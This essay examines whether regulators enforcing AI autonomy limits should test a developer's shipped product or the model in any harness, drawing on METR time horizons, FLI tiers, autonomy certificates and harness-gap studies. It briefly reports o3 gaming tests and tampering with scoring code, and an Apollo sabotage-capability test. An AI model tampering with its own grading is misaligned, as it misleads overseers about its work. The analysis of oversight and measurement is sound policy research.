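# Testing AI autonomy only in the developer's shipped product

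## Autonomy limits, models and the software around them

An AI autonomy limit is a rule that imposes stricter requirements on an AI system, or forbids it, once the system can do enough without human help. A regulator enforcing such a limit has to decide what to test. The simplest option is to test the product as the developer ships it, including its tools, step limits and approval prompts. But the same AI can stop after every step in one product and work for hours in another, so the choice of what to test can determine whether the limit applies.

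Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, covers most of that range in a single product. By default, the user has to approve each action, such as editing a file or running a command. Users can instead switch on automatic approval, which lets the assistant work until it finishes, has a question or is interrupted. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users turn on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. The median uninterrupted stretch of work lasts about 45 seconds, but the cut-off for the longest 0.1% rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Some multi-agent systems already run for hours. The increase in Claude Code was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic infers from this that existing models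 can handle more autonomy than people currently give them.

A tester who left the default settings alone would record a program that halts at every step. Changing one setting would make the program much more independent, even though the underlying AI would be the same.

### The model and its harness

The *model* is the trained network alone. It turns an input into an output and does nothing between calls. When an AI product seems to work on something for forty minutes, separate software called the *harness* (many sources call it a scaffold) keeps it going. The harness sends the model a task and a list of available tools. The model returns text, which may be a request to run a command. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the text so far and calls the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or money. An approval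 prompt is a pause between the request and the command, so removing it doesn't change the model.

The developer's own harness is therefore only one of many that could surround a given model. Outsiders can build others if they have access to the model itself, which developers commonly provide in one of two ways. An *API* lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers; the customer writes the harness, and the developer sees little of it. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

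### Keeping AI to tools

One influential case for limiting autonomy in particular comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger lies in combining three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). People have all three, which is why they are so effective and why software has so far struggled to replace them wholesale. A machine with all three at or above top human level could replace people wholesale. Aguirre expects that nobody could predict such a machine well enough to control it. Even if engineers learned to make it follow instructions, many of the dangers would remain, including the concentration of power in a few companies and conflict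 between states racing to build it first.

Aguirre's remedy is to avoid combining all three properties and to build "Tool AI" instead, which can be very capable so long as people stay in control of it. The chapter *Engineering the future*, on the Keep The Future Human website, argues that this would sacrifice little. Physics, for example, already has physicists, so it needs better instruments from AI. Aguirre accepts that the delay to some cures would be a real loss, but argues that humanity can recover from waiting and may not recover from rushing. People who think that advanced AI would be controllable, or that the delay would lead to a great many deaths, will not accept that trade. The argument still helps explain the interest in autonomy, because the leading models are already general and good at what they do, which leaves autonomy as the obvious property to withhold.

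The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (February 2025) turned the idea into a set of tiers. A regulator counts how many of the three properties a system has to a high degree, and the count determines the developer's duties. A further tier depends on computing power alone.

| Tier | Trigger | Duties before training | Duties before deployment |
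|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | None | None |
| 1 | Strong in one | None | Safety audits by national authorities, including adversarial testing |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved assessment that bounds the risk of major harm below a set level |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Certified formal verification that the system meets its specifications, including a kill-switch nobody can remove |
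| 4 | More than 10^27 operations in training, or 10^20 per second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

The institute defines a strongly autonomous system as one that can perform many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions "without significant human oversight or intervention". It gives self-driving vehicles, robots and financial trading bots as examples, and image classifiers and GPT-4 (OpenAI's 2023 model) as counterexamples.

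For a model that is already general and intelligent, the finding on autonomy determines whether it falls in tier 2 or tier 3. Tier 2 requires a numerical risk estimate, much as the United States requires a nuclear plant's operator to quantify the yearly risk of a meltdown. Tier 3 requires a mathematical proof that the system is controllable and will never resist being turned off. Aguirre conceded in 2025 that such proofs were feasible only for quite short programs and simple properties, but expected AI to widen that range. A developer who could not supply a proof would in effect face a ban.

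Some other schemes would have an outside body issue autonomy certificates for agents. Aguirre's definition of a passive system includes what the system could do after modest modification. All of these approaches require someone to determine how autonomous a system is.

### The case of o3

The institute's document also places a real model, OpenAI's o3, in tier 2 because o3 reasoned at a human level, could answer PhD-level science questions and was very general. The document gives no separate finding on autonomy, but tier 2 means that o3 was judged to have two of the properties, which implies that autonomy is the one it was judged to lack.

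Two months later METR, a research nonprofit that assesses whether advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, published a measurement of o3's *time horizon* as an agent. The time horizon is the length of the tasks that an AI agent completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) had introduced the measure that March.

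The procedure is fairly simple. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to the AI agent and fits a curve to the results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the curve as a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, which one can write as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where P(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a human time t, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals H the chance is exactly one half, so H is the time horizon. If β were 1, the agent would complete one in five of the tasks four times as long as H.

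METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that H describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs, which is typically several times less than the human's time. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that the agent can do any two-hour piece of office work. METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear success criteria and need little background knowledge, while most real jobs are messier.

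The model cannot attempt any of this without a harness, which METR has to choose. METR first tries the model on a small development set of tasks and fixes failures unrelated to ability. This is an example of *elicitation*, which means using prompts, tools, the harness, computing budget or further training to bring out the most a model can do. The effort put into elicitation varies. When METR evaluated a group of models from DeepSeek and Qwen, it spent about one workday on each and warned that other harnesses might bring out much more ability.

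For o3 the result was about an hour and a half, according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the safety document that accompanied the release. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists o3 at 94 minutes on the original tasks and at 121 minutes, with a range of 74 to 201, on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the change of tasks and to chance. Later models have exceeded both figures. The same table lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which METR first measured in December 2025, at 320 minutes. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

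In METR's runs, the o3 agent took many steps and used tools without human help, and it finished about half of the tasks that take a skilled human an hour and a half. That fits rather well with the institute's definition of strong autonomy, which includes the words "many-step tasks" and "without significant human oversight."

The institute could reply that it wrote in February 2025, before METR had published the measure or the result, that METR's tasks had no real-world consequences, and that succeeding half the time is a weak sort of independence. A better reply uses the institute's own example of a trading bot, which counts as strongly autonomous although no single trade would take an expert an hour. The definition therefore seems to concern the absence of supervision more than the difficulty of the work. Time horizon is at best a partial stand-in for what the institute had in mind, because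 an agent with a long time horizon can still request permission at each step, and a simple bot can run for years without requesting any.

That reply does not justify the classification, though. If autonomy means the absence of supervision, it depends even more directly on the harness, because the harness contains the approval prompts. If autonomy is a matter of degree, the institute needs a numerical threshold. An early version of GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes on METR's enlarged set of tasks. The institute calls GPT-4 not strongly autonomous, which suggests a threshold above 3.5 minutes, but its definition does not specify whether two hours would exceed it.

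Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 26 AIs and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A regulator who set the limit at a 10-minute horizon might see models cross it almost as soon as they came near.

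The tier depends on which harness the classifier assumes. If a company offered o3 only as a chat window that answers one message at a time and has no tools, o3 would take no actions, and tier 2 would be reasonable. There is a serious case for tier 3 when o3 runs in METR's harness. The product OpenAI shipped was somewhere in between, with web browsing, a Python environment, file search, memory and automations. The tiers also impose duties before training as well as before deployment, and before training there may be no product to examine. A regulator at that stage would have to guess which harness the developer will ship, or assume one.

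### What a rule could test

Some of the confusion arises because people use "autonomous" to describe what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what a finished product does. A rule could require testing any of these, and the results can differ for the same model.

A test of what the model *can do* measures how far it gets when given a goal and good equipment. METR's time horizon is one example. Another is one of the tests of o3 by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI. Apollo explicitly instructed o3 to sabotage another model. According to OpenAI's system card, the result therefore measures how capable o3 is of sabotage, not whether it would be inclined to attempt it.

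A model's tendencies are what it does without being specifically asked. METR detected o3 gaming its tests in roughly 1% of attempts. In one task, which asked o3 to make a computation run faster, it successfully tampered with the scoring code in 5 of 24 runs. The tendency that matters most for an autonomy limit is how readily the model stops to consult a person. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A model might be able to work alone for hours but habitually not do so. Such tendencies are an unreliable basis for a limit because further training can change them, and sometimes so can a different instruction in the harness.

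The shipped product's behavior depends on the model, the harness and the user together. Anthropic concludes that autonomy is "not a fixed property of a model or system" and that tests before release cannot fully capture it. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a human nearly 5 hours, while only one in a thousand stretches of work in Claude Code lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns against subtracting one figure from the other, because METR's measures human working time and its own measures elapsed time. It still takes the two together as a sign that people give models less autonomy than the models can handle.

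Under the Future of Life Institute's definition, a system qualifies if it "is able to" act without oversight. This wording refers to ability, but a reader could take "system" to mean either the model in any harness or the product as the developer ships it.

### A notation for the test

Let A(M, h, b) be the measured autonomy of model M in harness h with computing budget b. The budget limits how much text the model may produce, how many steps it may take and how long it may run. A could be a time horizon in minutes or another score, as long as everyone uses the same tasks. In METR's table, o3's time horizon rose by 27 minutes largely because the tasks changed.

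METR's data show why A should be treated as depending on the harness h as well as the model M. When METR moved from its old testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, it ran o3 in both on the same original tasks. A was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. The uncertainty ranges overlap almost entirely, but in a task-by-task comparison o3 did better in Vivaria by more than chance would explain. METR took this as reasonable evidence that o3 was somewhat sensitive to its harness. On the enlarged set of tasks the difference nearly vanished, at 116 minutes against 119. Both harnesses were competent, and METR ran both without trying to make either weak. Even so, a 90-minute limit on the original tasks would have let o3 through if it was tested in Inspect and stopped it if it was tested in Vivaria.

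Now let T be the autonomy threshold, the level at which the stricter duties or the ban begin, and let h₀ and b₀ be the harness and the budget in the product on sale. The shipped-product test comes down to one inequality:

A(M, h₀, b₀) < T

If it holds, the product passes. The test covers no other harness and no larger budget. People who want AI kept to tools usually want A(M, h, b) to stay below T for every harness and budget that somebody is likely to use. A pass supports that wider claim only if no likely combination does much better than the shipped one, and one has to measure whether any does.

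## How a test on the shipped product would run

The most complete published design for such a test is the certificate system that Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. An outside body would examine each agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate. They define autonomy as how far the developer has designed the agent to work without its user's involvement. They present the certificate mainly as a way to inform other developers and auditors, but a regulator could fairly easily attach a limit to it, for example by requiring a licence for any agent above a certain level.

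### Five levels defined by the user's role

Each level corresponds to a role the user plays while the agent works. The user is usually a person but can be another AI agent that has handed over a task.

| Level | User's role | Who does what | Controls the product must have | Examples (June 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans; the agent acts only on request or after approval | User-managed planning | Microsoft Copilot |
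| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can edit or take over at any point | Handover in both directions, a shared view of progress | OpenAI's Operator |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | Ways to give feedback beyond yes or no | Gemini Deep Research |
| L4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential | Approval requests, with conditions the user can set | Devin |
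| L5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read its logs | An emergency off-switch | The AI Scientist |

Feng and colleagues take one agent through all five levels, keeping the model, tools, computer and request the same. The user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy. At L1, the user searches and reads, and the agent suggests queries and summarises documents on demand. At L5, the agent returns a finished report with its own data analysis, and the user can only watch the agent or shut it down. The middle levels are closer together than they appear in the table. An L3 agent asks what sort of report the user wants, while an L4 agent picks a bulleted format and asks the user to approve it.

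The levels don't measure what an agent can affect. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day without supervision ranks as highly autonomous, while one that has a browser and a terminal but checks in constantly ranks lower. Feng and colleagues call the range of things an agent can do its agency, and treat it as something regulators can control separately.

### From the autonomy case to the certificate

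A developer who wants a certificate gives the evaluator a working copy of the agent, set up privately for testing, and an *autonomy case*, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a stated level and no higher. It is modeled on the safety case, which defines what a system must achieve to count as safe in a particular setting, gives evidence that the system achieves it, and states the conditions under which the argument holds. A developer claiming L3 would presumably have to show that the agent reliably stops to consult the user when the user's preferences matter.

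The evaluator then runs private tests to see whether the agent behaves as the autonomy case claims. If it does, the developer gets the certificate; otherwise, the developer can submit a revised agent or case. Feng and colleagues suggest that the evaluator could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company, much as companies already issue security certificates for websites.

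The certificate states the maximum autonomy level for a particular model with particular prompts and tools in a particular environment. The developer stores it with the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents can read it. It covers model M only in the shipped harness h₀.

The developer must renew the certificate when the specifications or the environment change. If the agent gains a tool that can alter a database, for example, it has new occasions to ask for approval. If it moves from a document editor to a shared whiteboard, the user and the agent can divide the work differently. Renewal repeats the whole procedure. The evaluator could move faster when the update is minor, but deciding which updates are minor is a separate problem.

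### The assisted evaluation

The evaluator still needs a way to determine the level. Ordinary benchmarks are little use here, because they typically record only whether the agent finished the task. Reading the harness's code is cheap and gives a first impression, but it misses how the user and the agent actually interact. Feng and colleagues therefore sketch an *assisted evaluation*, in which a user stands by to help and keeps a log of everything they do. It works like this:

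1. The evaluator chooses a set of tasks and a pass mark, and the agent attempts the tasks alone. If it reaches the pass mark, it is L5.
2. If it falls short, it tries again with a user who does only what an L4 user would do, such as approving and rejecting actions.
3. If it still falls short, the user becomes more involved in each further round, first answering questions and giving feedback as at L3, then sharing the work as at L2, and so on.
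4. Once the agent passes, the evaluator reads the log and matches the help it records to one of the five levels.

Suppose the pass mark is 80%. An agent that completes 35% of the tasks alone, 60% with approvals and 85% when it can consult the user is an L3 agent. An L1 agent would need five rounds, so an evaluator can save money by starting at the level they expect and moving up or down from there.

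This procedure measures how much help the agent needed, but autonomy is defined by how much user involvement the developer designed in. An agent that never consults anybody and gets half its tasks wrong would fail the first round. The evaluator would then add help until the agent passed, so it would be rated L3 or L2 even though its real users have no role. Incompetence therefore lowers the level just as oversight does, and harder tasks would lower the level of every agent.

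*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) rates autonomy from 1 to 5 by how much the user had to steer. This score has a similar flaw, because an agent that runs out of turns gets a 1, the same as an agent that failed despite heavy steering. An evaluator could reduce the problem by using tasks the product is sold to do and publishing the success rate in each round alongside the level.

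### The case for testing the product

A test on the shipped product examines the system the public uses. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, argue that risk arises in the deployed system, so an agent with credentials to a bank's live systems poses a different risk from the same agent in a sandbox with read-only access. Little information about the safety of deployed systems is public. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used agents and found that only four had a safety document about the agent itself rather than the underlying model. The developers of 25 of the agents disclosed no internal safety results. A rule requiring product tests would produce evidence that mostly does not exist today.

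A test on the shipped product would also include the people who supervise it. METR's time-horizon runs involve no user, so they leave out any benefit from supervision. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users interrupt it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, even though they also auto-approve actions more often. Experienced users seem to have moved from checking each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

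A test on the shipped product is also easier to reproduce, because anyone can obtain the same version and run it with the same settings. The result of a capability test, by contrast, depends on how hard the tester tried. Under an example protocol from METR, elicitation is adequate if another team could not rapidly and predictably improve the score, and two competent teams might disagree about whether that is true. The protocol also allows a budget of a few million dollars and around a month of work.

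This advantage shrinks once the test includes a user. Human users differ from one another, so Feng and colleagues allow an AI to play the user, which is cheaper and easier to repeat. But in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 AI simulators with 451 people who played the customers in a customer-service benchmark of 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, volunteered information up front and rarely pushed back on errors, which raised agents' success rates above those with real people. The best simulator scored 76 out of 100 for resemblance to humans, while people compared with one another scored 92.7.

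In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which AI played the user. In an assisted evaluation, a 9-point difference could easily decide which round an agent passes in, and therefore its level. Simulated users also made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. Using the same simulator for everybody would make the results repeatable without making them accurate.

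The argument I would expect developers to care about most is about incentives.

Under a certificate, a company could lower its product's autonomy level by adding approval requests. If a regulator looked only at the model, the company would annoy its customers and gain nothing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability, which a regulator can do only if its test covers those requirements. The drawback is that a developer could also lower the level by shipping weaker software.

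### Whether autonomy is a design decision

Certificates depend on the premise that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. Feng and colleagues point out that a developer can take a model that does well on every benchmark and make it consult the user before each action. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) uses "autonomy" to mean the most complex task an agent can reliably complete without help, but this difference is mostly one of terminology. It matters more whether design choices determine how much an agent does alone.

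Developers can lower autonomy. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent software, describes autonomy as a harness parameter that an operator can adjust for each task or tool. A single product often covers several levels of autonomy. Staufer and colleagues place ordinary chat in ChatGPT at L1 and its deep research mode at L3 to L5. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, is at L1 to L3 while a customer designs an agent, and at L5 once a change in the company's data triggers that agent.

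Raising autonomy is harder. A developer can remove every approval request from a weak agent, but the resulting L5 agent will fail, and customers would soon stop leaving it unsupervised. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is what one would expect if capability makes autonomy worth having, although Anthropic cannot separate the effect of better models from that of growing trust. The framework in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) rates an agent's capability and its allowed autonomy separately, but sets a maximum autonomy level for each capability level.

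The premise seems about half right. Capability limits how much autonomy is useful, but the developer decides how far below that limit the product operates. A low autonomy level therefore gives a regulator only weak evidence that the model is not very capable.

Users can also change the settings, which further complicates the premise. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. A certificate based on the default settings would not have described those sessions. Since Feng and colleagues want the certificate to state a maximum, the evaluator should arguably test the most permissive setting the product offers. But then many products would be rated near the top of the scale. Staufer and colleagues put browser agents at L4 to L5, and ChatGPT Agent, which ranges from L2 to L4, would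 count as L4.

### How much an approval is worth

Feng and colleagues concede that the difference between L4 and L5 may not matter much for risk. They imagine a safety framework that treats the ability to earn money unaided as a warning sign. In their example, an L5 agent succeeds and an L4 agent fails, so the L4 agent looks safer. But if the L4 agent needs only a simple approval from its user to succeed, the two carry similar risks.

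This concession looks important given how people use approvals. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls this "approval fatigue".

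Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing the requests with an automated check, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects. Neither fact easily explains the decline over a session. Users also rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People apparently think harder when an agent consults them about what to do than when it asks for permission to carry on. If a regulator has to draw a line on this scale, that is a reason to draw it between L3 and L4.

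Hsu and colleagues have a possible remedy. They also use five tiers, one of which is for agents that need a person's approval for every material action. An agent belongs there only if the logs show that reviewers take their time and sometimes edit or reject what it proposes. If reviewers approve everything by reflex, the agent moves up a tier, whatever its settings are. A bank could also insert harmless but incorrect proposals to see whether anyone notices. This is a better test of oversight than counting approval requests, but it needs logs from the real deployment, so a regulator testing a product before release would have to rely on a trial.

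Risk depends on more than whether a person genuinely approves an action. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action, not on who authorised it. Hsu and colleagues think that, other things equal, a fully autonomous agent that can only read is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval, but the five levels would rank them the other way round.

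Claude Code is an example of a product that became more autonomous and less risky at the same time. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on most of its non-enterprise plans. A classifier now reviews each action in place of the user and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. This change made the product more autonomous, yet the classifier had blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study, far more than the testers did. Enterprise and API customers initially had to opt in, so for a time the same model had two defaults, and an evaluator would have had to decide which one was the shipped product.

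The certificate's narrow scope also causes a problem when a regulator tests only the developer's product, because nobody has to test what a customer builds around the same model. Hsu and colleagues' profiles are equally narrow, and a change of model or harness that could alter the tested behaviour normally voids them. But in their scheme each bank is responsible for its own deployment, including profiling the new combination.

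### An invented product

A made-up example will be useful from here on. Docket, which does not exist, is an assistant for programming and office work. An equally imaginary rule requires a licence for any agent with a time horizon of 8 hours or more. Docket's harness pauses every 20 steps and waits for the user to approve the next one. The evaluator runs Docket as sold, approves at every pause, offers no advice and measures a time horizon of 3 hours. In the earlier notation,

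A(M, h₀, b₀) = 3 hours < T = 8 hours

and Docket passes.

Docket may still be able to complete an 8-hour task. If β is 1 in the curve given earlier, its chance of completing one is 1/(1 + 8/3), or about 27%. A customer who made four independent attempts would have a 72% chance of at least one success, but would also need to recognise which attempt had worked.

The pauses don't affect the 3-hour figure, because the evaluator approved every time, but they greatly affect Docket's rating on the five-level scale. Docket stops at step 20 if nobody is there to approve, so it fails every longer task and cannot be L5. If a user is there to click, about 15 times for a 300-step task, it may well reach the pass mark and qualify as L4. If the developer removed the pauses, the same model doing the same work would be rated L5.

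The pauses also provide little oversight. Feng and colleagues want L4 agents to seek approval for consequential actions, but Docket seeks it every 20 steps. It could delete a database at step 13 without approval, then ask permission to read a file at step 20. If dangerous commands were equally likely at every step, only one in 20 would come up for approval. If users refused those at the rate Anthropic's testers did, they would stop about 0.7% of all dangerous commands.

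The 3-hour figure is for Docket's model in Docket's harness. In a better harness, the same model might manage 4 hours, which would still be under the limit, or 12, which would be well over it.

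## How much a change of harness moves the score

Whether Docket's pass means much depends on its *harness gap*, the difference between the autonomy a model shows in its shipped harness and the most it shows in any harness that others can build. Nobody can measure the whole gap, because nobody can try every harness. But since late 2025 several researchers have kept a model fixed, changed the harness and compared the scores. The differences they found range from undetectable to more than 30 percentage points.

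### Claude Code and Codex against METR's harnesses

METR measures most time horizons in one of two harnesses of its own. ReAct is a plain loop in which the agent takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Before every action, Triframe calls the model once for strategic advice, several times to propose actions, and more times to rate them. It then carries out the top-rated action.

Sceptics suspected that METR's two harnesses, ReAct and Triframe, understate what models can do, since Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into Claude Code and Codex (OpenAI's programming assistant). In February 2026 METR tested this by measuring the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. It compared them with the time horizons it already had for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. Early measurements had suggested that ReAct was the better of the two for Opus 4.5 and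 Triframe for GPT-5.

Neither commercial harness was clearly better than the one it was compared with. METR tested this with *bootstrap samples*, which imitate repeats of the experiment. Each sample is the same size as the original set of results and is drawn from it at random, with each result put back before the next draw. METR recalculated both time horizons on each sample and counted how often each harness came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, about what chance would give. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favours Triframe, but not by enough to be statistically significant.

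These percentages measure how certain the ranking is, not how large the gap is. A harness that was slightly but consistently better could score higher in nearly every sample.

METR gave Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and GPT-5 a budget of 16 million in every harness. Using the same budget could have been unfair to the commercial harnesses if they use more tokens. The score of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off within its budget, so METR ran it again with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

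METR mentions other caveats. OpenAI also had a version of GPT-5 specialised for Codex, which might have done better there, although METR doubts it would have more than doubled the time horizon. The software connecting the two products to METR's tasks was still rough, and extra prompting against giving up early might have helped moderately. These caveats matter to anyone enforcing a limit, since doubling Docket's time horizon would take it from 3 hours to 6.

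The transcripts suggest one reason the commercial harnesses did not win. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its work with a short report to a user who was not there, offering for example to commit its changes to git, a system for tracking versions of code. METR thought the model did not seem to realise that the evaluation was fully automated, and that the lack of dialogue might have confused it. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had different problems. In one run it made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In several others it could query a function only a limited number of times, used most of those queries in an automated script, and forgot to print the answers.

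People mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and often check in on the work, so an evaluator who runs such a product unattended may understate what it does for its customers. For these two models, though, METR's evidence is fairly reassuring about the shipped-product test, because the shipped harness and a general-purpose harness produced roughly the same results.

### Tracing the large gaps

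People often cite two much larger gaps as evidence for the opposite view. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses both to argue that, among leading models of similar ability, the harness often affects scores on long tasks more than the model does. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of hard programming tasks, Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of the same kind, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% in one harness and 34% in another.

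Zhang and colleagues credit the first pair to Morph's *SWE-bench Pro* (2026), a web page by a company whose own search tool competes on the benchmark. The lower figure comes from Scale AI's SEAL leaderboard, which runs every model in the same harness (SWE-Agent, according to Scale Labs). A chart by the software company Quesma (2026) marks the higher figure as self-reported. The two scores therefore come from different testers, and probably from different settings. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, stopped every model after 50 turns. If Scale kept that cap for Opus 4.5, it may explain part of the 9.5-point difference.

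Settings can affect a score more than the choice of harness. Scale Labs reports a score of 23.3% for GPT-5 in SWE-Agent, while *SWE-Bench Pro* reports 41.8% in the same harness at high reasoning effort. This 18.5-point difference is nearly twice the well-known difference between harnesses.

Zhang and colleagues credit the 34-point gap to Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), who ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. Sonnet 4.5 was not one of those models. The figure probably comes from the project's public leaderboard, which was due to add newer models.

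The higher score was in SWE-Agent, which specialises in editing code repositories, and the lower one was in the project's Generalist, a multi-purpose agent also used for customer service and for reproducing scientific papers. GPT-5 fell 34 points in the same switch, from 46% to 12%. Yet Zhang and colleagues also cite an Epoch AI analysis from December 2025 in which the choice of harness changed GPT-5's score by at most 11 points on the full SWE-bench Verified. A general-purpose harness isn't necessarily a bad one. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses a simple loop by default and lists results from Claude Code and Codex separately. The most likely explanation for the large drops is that the Generalist suits these tasks badly. Kapoor and colleagues themselves warn that harnesses can fail silently and make an agent look weaker than it is.

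All these scores are now old. By November 2026, Morph listed 61.5% as the top score in Scale's standard harness and a vendor-reported 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. The gaps are still useful as examples, but they don't describe current products.

### Comparisons under controlled conditions

An agent rarely solves the same set of tasks on two runs, so results would differ somewhat even between identical harnesses. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, used this run-to-run variation as the baseline for comparing harnesses. They ran seven models in Claude Code, in its open-source rival OpenCode, and in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a single command-line tool. They then reran many of the same combinations unchanged.

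On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as running the same harness again. Changing the model altered 26%. Opus 5.5, the strongest model in all three harnesses, solved 36, 37 and 36 of the tasks in three runs of Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. With so few tasks, a 13-point difference between harnesses would be statistically significant only about half the time, which means many published gaps are too small to interpret. On a larger set of 445 easier tasks, which four of the models attempted, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of the twelve comparisons.

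Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, got a similar result from 300 trials, running two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, scores differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses. Even the 8-point gap had a 95% interval of zero to 18 points.

Vats and Golev also measured token use by dividing all the tokens a harness used, including those on failed tasks, by the number of tasks solved. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose needed about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode about 1.15 million, a 40-fold difference. They note that the harnesses may count tokens somewhat differently, so the true ratio is uncertain. If the counts are comparable, a million tokens would be enough to solve about 35 tasks in Goose and fewer than one in OpenCode. Two harnesses that score the same with a large token budget could therefore score very differently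 with a small one, which is why the notation A(M, h, b) lists the budget b separately.

These were mostly short tasks, and long ones matter more for an autonomy limit. The best evidence on long tasks comes from *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), which has 100 investment-banking tasks that take a banker 5 hours on average and up to 21. Graders score the resulting spreadsheets and presentations against long lists of criteria. Over three runs, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 53.0 in OpenHands, 53.2 in OpenCode and 52.9 in Goose. GPT-5.2 averaged 54.5, 56.1 and 56.7, in the same order. Running time varied much more, with GPT-5.2 taking about 16 minutes per task in OpenCode and 30 in OpenHands. But even the best models failed nearly half of the criteria, so the study is weak evidence of how much the harness matters for models that can do the work.

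Other controlled studies do find large gaps. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in both Claude Code and Codex on 98 scientific data-analysis tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 14.1 points higher in Claude Code and Kimi K3 scored 6.6 higher, but Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 15.5 points higher in Codex and Seed2.1 Pro scored 5.6 higher. Averaged over the four models, the two harnesses are within a tenth of a point of each other, so neither is clearly better overall, although the choice matters a great deal for each model.

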